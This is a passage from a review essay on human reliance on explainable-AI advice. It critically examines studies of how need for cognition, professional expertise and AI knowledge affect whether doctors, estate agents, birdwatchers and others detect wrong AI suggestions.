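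The job-application study counts against this idea. Participants had to request explanations, but those with a high need for cognition did not over-rely less or perform better with the more complex ones. Cau and Spano also cite the 2024 study of contrastive explanations by Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues as a sign that the trait doesn't always predict accuracy or learning. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to randomly vary whether explanations appear automatically or on request, with the same task and AI for everyone.

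### Explanations for students who avoid them

Software could use need for cognition to decide who needs encouragement, even if the trait's average effect is uncertain. Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter forcing for people who don't enjoy thinking, since these people didn't seem to mind it. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) tried something close to this in *Initial results on personalizing explanations of AI hints in an ITS*. An ITS, or intelligent tutoring system, gives students hints while they solve problems. This one could also explain why it had given a hint.

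The researchers adapted the explanations for students who scored low on both need for cognition and conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and persistent. Earlier work had found that these students tend not to use the explanations unprompted, but benefit when they do. With the adapted version, they used the explanations more, understood the hints better and learned more.

These results suggest that low scorers can benefit when the design gets them to engage. They are weaker evidence for tailoring, because the adapted version might have helped other students just as much. If it did, the tutor could show it to everyone and skip the personality questionnaire. Tailoring would be worthwhile if the extra encouragement slowed down or annoyed students who already read the explanations. This should be checked, because high scorers gave forcing lower ratings in the meal-photograph experiment.

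## What professional knowledge changes

Someone who enjoys thinking can still know too little to judge an AI's explanation. In the ELM and the MOA model, careful judgement requires ability as well as motivation, so experts should be better than other people at telling good explanations from poor ones. Studies of doctors, estate agents and birdwatchers support this only partly. Experts seem better at rejecting wrong advice, but there is little evidence that they do so by examining the explanation.

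### Knowledge of the subject and knowledge of AI

Laypeople felt less able to follow the medical information in Ahn and colleagues' scenarios, but a cardiologist would have had little trouble with the same result. The reader's expertise therefore matters as well as the professionalism of the decision. Familiarity with AI is separate from expertise in the subject. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) is about users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds, whose knowledge of both birds and AI varies. A lifelong birdwatcher, for example, may have no idea how the app works.

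Knowing the subject could make someone a better judge of an explanation. If the bank's system gives Jane's high credit score as the reason for refusing her a loan, an experienced loan officer will see that the reason makes no sense. Most people in the AI-doctor experiment probably couldn't have checked the AI's reason this way.

But knowledge could also make an explanation unnecessary. An officer who has already noticed Jane's debt repayments learns nothing from an explanation that mentions them. The quality of an explanation should therefore affect experts more than novices if experts are better at judging explanations, but less if they don't need them.

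Both predictions are hard to test cleanly because researchers can't randomly assign people to medical training. Experts and novices also differ in other ways, such as their confidence and how seriously they take a test in their own field.

### Arrows on chest X-rays

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, studied doctors who often have to read chest X-rays without much training in it. They recruited 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine and 106 radiologists, all in the US or Canada. Each physician saw eight cases, each with a correct suggested diagnosis. For half the cases, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. About half the physicians read that the advice came from an AI, and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

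The analysis covers six of the eight cases. It leaves out one in which the patient was healthy, so there was nothing for the arrows to point at, and one in which the arrows failed to appear.

| Effect of adding arrows | Internal and emergency physicians | Radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct diagnoses | +5.7 points (p = .042) | +3.4 points (p = .12) |
| Rating of the advice, from 1 to 7 | +0.24 (p = .011) | +0.11 (p = .195) |

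The rating combined agreement, usefulness, trust and willingness to consult the same source again. Arrows hardly changed how confident either group felt about the diagnosis.

These results are weak evidence that experts need explanations less, because the researchers tested the effect in each group separately. The two effects on accuracy differ by 2.3 points, and the published p-values imply a 95% interval for that difference of about −5 to +9 points. Radiologists also had little room to improve, since they got 88% of cases right without arrows when they thought the advice came from a colleague. On the hardest case, the arrows seemed to help them a good deal too.

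A more serious problem is that the advice was always right, so the researchers counted a diagnosis as correct whenever the physician agreed with it. The arrows may have helped physicians see the abnormality, or they may just have made the advice more convincing, which would do harm whenever the advice was wrong. Gaube and colleagues expect participants would often have accepted wrong advice, since physicians in their previous study of the same cases did.

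In the US, 132 radiologists and 88 internal or emergency physicians read X-rays with a simulated AI that was wrong about two cases in eight. Some saw a box around the important area of the X-ray, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison. Wrong advice misled most of the participants.

| Physicians' correct diagnoses | Box on the X-ray | Typical X-ray for comparison |
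| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes clearly worked better when the AI was right, but physicians did badly with either explanation when it was wrong. All the physicians had explanations, so the figures can't show whether explanations made wrong advice more persuasive.

Expertise did matter for ratings. On a scale from −4 to 4, radiologists rated correct advice 1.23 points more useful than wrong advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.39 points more useful, and this difference between the groups was significant (adjusted p = .002). This is good evidence that subject knowledge helps people tell right advice from wrong. It is weaker evidence about explanations, because the type of explanation made no significant difference to usefulness ratings. A radiologist who could see that a diagnosis was wrong would have rated it as useless whatever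 explanation came with it.

### Reasoning from a language model

A written explanation can give an argument, whereas an arrow or a box can only show where to look. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations on 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases, ranging from easy to difficult, from a medical journal's image quiz, using a short description and a CT or MRI scan. One group had no AI, and the other three each saw GPT-4's answers in a different format. GPT-4 is an old model by 2026 standards.

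The "standard" answer gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation, and sometimes just paraphrased the description of the patient, which makes it close to a placebic explanation. Another format listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each. The last format gave step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis. In the table, following the list means giving the first diagnosis on it.

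| GPT-4's answer | Gain in accuracy over no AI | Followed a right diagnosis, sound explanation | Followed a right diagnosis, faulty explanation | Followed a wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 5.0 points | 90% | 81% | 31% |
| List of five | 2.5 points | 88% | 75% | 80% |
| Step by step | 12.2 points | 91% | 94% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was significant (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's mistakes. That may be true compared with the list, which radiologists followed even when it was wrong. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the nearly empty standard answer (30% and 31%).

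Part of the advantage over the standard answer must have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right about 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this difference (p = .016). The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all the formats were equally right or wrong, but this also left them with fewer cases.

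The radiologists also paid surprisingly little attention to faults in the reasoning. They followed right diagnoses 94% of the time when the step-by-step explanation was faulty and 91% when it was sound. The two figures come from different cases, so the small difference means little. Accepting a right diagnosis despite a bad argument isn't a mistake, but the similar rates suggest that the radiologists were judging the diagnosis more than the argument for it. They also rated the AI's help about equally in all three formats, although one format helped them much more than the others.

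The experiment suggests that experts can need explanations too. When radiologists worked on cases from their own subspecialty, step-by-step reasoning raised their accuracy by 13 points compared with no AI (p = .003). Gaube and colleagues' radiologists probably gained less from arrows because their cases were easier. Whether an expert needs an explanation depends on how hard the case is for that expert, which can't be inferred from a job title.

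### Explanations that agree with the expert

Experts can compare the AI's reasons for a diagnosis with their own. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists assessing how far cancers had spread became more confident in the AI when its explanation matched what they had seen, and less confident when an explanation exposed an error.

Agreement between a clinician's reasons and an AI's may have only a small effect on trust. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* compared the features that clinicians and the AI gave as reasons for a diagnosis. When both had reached the same diagnosis, clinicians trusted the AI slightly more if their reasons overlapped, but the correlation was 0.087, which would account for less than 1% of the variation in trust.

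Familiar methods can also have an advantage over new explanations. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians trusted the Centor score, an established way of assessing sore throats, slightly more than an AI that showed how much each symptom had contributed to its result. So it isn't surprising that explanations have mixed effects on trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found that explanations were associated with higher trust in four of seven studies of medical imaging.

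It can be sensible for experts who are usually right to trust an explanation because it agrees with them, but this can also lead them to dismiss a good explanation for an unexpected diagnosis. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* cites two studies that found explanations matter even more when the AI's conclusion may differ from the clinician's.

### Explanations that make experts doubt themselves

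An explanation that contradicts an expert can also change what the expert thinks of their own ability. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which people with relevant jobs decided whether to make a prediction themselves or hand it to an AI. They chose without seeing the AI's answer, and their pay depended on the results.

In the first, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of four flats. Before they started, everyone saw three examples of the AI's predictions. Half also saw charts of how the AI used each feature of a flat, such as its size or age, to predict prices in general. The agents then said how often they expected to get within 10% of the listing price.

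| Estate agents | Without charts | With charts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected to be right | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Were right | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Handed to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error, including flats handed to the AI | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The charts didn't make the agents significantly better at predicting prices (p = .22), but did reduce their overconfidence. The agents left more of the predictions to the AI, and the average error fell by 45%. Leaving every prediction to the AI, whose average error was €113,524, would have reduced the error further. Although the agents were experts by profession, they weren't experts at predicting listing prices from eight facts about a flat.

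The agents may have learned from the charts how to price flats. To test this, the researchers had them decide about one flat before seeing any details of it. If they had learned from the charts, their predictions should have improved for such flats too, but there was no sign of this. The sample was small, though, so they may still have learned something.

The second experiment involved 30 loans and 200 finance or insurance workers. The researchers removed inattentive participants, leaving 152. The charts reduced average overconfidence from 11.8 to 4.2 percentage points and increased the share of loans people handed over from 53.5% to 59.1%. Correct predictions rose from 63.2% to 66.0% (p = .042).

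Participants also rated their confidence for each loan. The researchers had already found out which loans were easy by giving them to other people.

| Loans | Accuracy of the earlier group | Confidence without charts | Confidence with charts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |
| Hard | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |

The paper concludes that charts helped people tell which loans they could judge, but the effect was small. The gap in confidence between easy and hard loans grew from 2.3 to 5.2 points, while the gap in accuracy was 34 points. People also became more underconfident about the easy loans. Most of the improvement in this table therefore came from a general loss of confidence, which helped because people were too confident overall to begin with. The same charts could harm experts who already doubted themselves too much.

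Confidence fell mainly among people who said the AI's approach was not very similar to their own. This fits the idea that knowledge matters because it gives people their own method of valuing flats, which they can doubt when the AI's differs. A complete novice has no such method. But the researchers didn't vary how far the AI's approach differed from people's own, and they asked about similarity after people had seen the charts. So participants who were already unsure of themselves may have been more likely to say that the AI did things differently.

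Both experiments used an AI that was useful. According to the paper, charts showing misleading patterns could shift people's confidence in the wrong direction. An expert might lose confidence just as easily after seeing a bad explanation, and these experiments can't show whether experts would tell a bad explanation from a good one.

### Right bird, wrong reason

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) varied whether the AI's explanation was correct. They asked 136 people to identify twelve birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and explanation. The AI misidentified half of the birds. Half of its right answers and half of its wrong answers came with an incorrect explanation.

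Some people read a written explanation, for example that the bird had a yellow belly and black stripes on its breast. Others saw the three most similar photographs from the AI's training data. An explanation counted as correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, even if that species was wrong. Incorrect text contained a factual error about the named species, and incorrect sets of photographs included at least two birds of other species.

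The researchers gave everyone a short test and sorted them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. The published figures imply these results for the main task:

| Birds identified correctly | Alone | With the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-experts, text | 6% | 46% |
| Non-experts, photographs | 8% | 43% |
| Experts, text | 48% | 57% |
| Experts, photographs | 46% | 55% |

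The AI alone scored 50%. Non-experts gained far more from it, but only experts did better with the AI than it did by itself.

The most relevant cases here are those in which a person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Morrison and colleagues expected experts to be better at distinguishing correct explanations from incorrect ones. Instead, the correctness of the explanation mattered more to non-experts, and this interaction was significant for photographs (p = .03) and borderline for text (p = .05). For photographs with neutral wording, the coefficients imply that people switched to the AI's right answer this often:

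| | Incorrect photographs | Correct photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-experts | 61% | 81% |
| Experts | 31% | 30% |

This is the opposite of what we would expect if ability led people to scrutinise explanations more closely. The task helps explain the result. Anyone can see whether three photographs show similar birds, so non-experts could check these explanations without knowing any species. Experts may have compared the AI's answer with their own knowledge and largely ignored the photographs. They had already misidentified these birds, so they were relying on their knowledge where it was weakest.

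The exact percentages may not be reliable. The published coefficients suggest that when the advice was right but the explanation was wrong, experts were much more likely than non-experts to accept the advice for text, but much less likely for photographs. A missing minus sign would explain this discrepancy.

Experts had a clear advantage when they were right and the AI was wrong. Their odds of keeping the right answer were more than 20 times those of non-experts, with either type of explanation. Even in these cases, there was no evidence that experts responded more to the quality of explanations. But that is almost impossible to test, because non-experts identified so few birds alone that they had hardly any right answers to give up. With text explanations, 28 non-experts each saw six birds that the AI got wrong, and at a 6% success rate they would have started with only about ten right answers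 in total.

When the AI's advice was wrong, people were less likely to keep a right answer if the accompanying photographs matched the AI's answer (the coefficient for correct explanations is −1.40). The paper's text states the opposite in one place, but the coefficient makes more sense, because three matching photographs of the wrong species could make a mistake look convincing, while mismatched ones could reveal it. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, but its three photographs all showed Tennessee warblers. When the AI is wrong, an explanation that faithfully supports its answer can therefore be more dangerous than a faulty one.

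### People who know about AI

*The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) suggests that people who understand AI may be less likely than others to see through an uninformative explanation. Participants with and without an AI background watched videos of three robots fetching food for stranded space explorers. The robots did exactly the same things but commented on their actions differently. One gave reasons in everyday language, another just stated what it was doing, and the third showed numbers called Q-values.

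A Q-value is the AI's estimate of how good an action would be in a given situation. The robot picks the action with the highest value, so people who see the values can tell what determined its choice. But they can't tell from the values why one action, such as turning left, scored higher than another.

Participants rated the robots on qualities such as intelligence and how understandable they were, and explained their preferences in writing. People with and without an AI background both trusted the numbers too much, but for different reasons, and those with an AI background were more prone to it. Both groups liked explanations that seemed humanlike but disagreed about what made them so. Both also found uses for the explanations that the researchers hadn't intended.

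Ehsan and colleagues connect these differences to what people learn in technical training. They cite research on how data science students come to see the world as data, and a study in which business analysts used an accuracy score to judge whether a system was good or bad, while data scientists considered what kinds of mistakes had produced the same score. The data scientists' reading is more sophisticated, but the same habit could lead them to find meaning in numbers that contain very little.

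This does not fit easily with a simple version of the ELM in which more ability means less reliance on cues. People who know how AI systems work may treat a number as a cue and be more impressed by it than a layperson would be. This is easier to explain with the unimodel, because people with technical training may hold an extra belief, such as that numbers show what an algorithm is really doing, and reason from it. Other studies have found AI knowledge more helpful. Khadar and colleagues linked it to fewer inappropriate responses to advice, although their analysis was exploratory.

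Physicians who said they knew more about AI also did better in Gaube and colleagues' X-ray experiment. Each extra point on a five-point scale of AI knowledge multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.34. But nearly half of these physicians believed the advice they received came from a human radiologist, so an understanding of AI can't easily explain the result. Since being correct meant agreeing with the advice, it could mean that physicians who felt knowledgeable were more willing to accept whatever advice they read.

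Ehsan and colleagues warn that developers tend to design explanations as if people like themselves will use them. If the people who build a bank's credit model also choose how it explains refusals, they may pick a table of scores that reassures them but is meaningless to Jane. But the robot study measured people's impressions of genuine numbers, so it can't show whether an AI background helps people notice false ones. Researchers could test that by sometimes showing Q-values that favour a different action from the one the robot takes, and counting how many people in each group notice.
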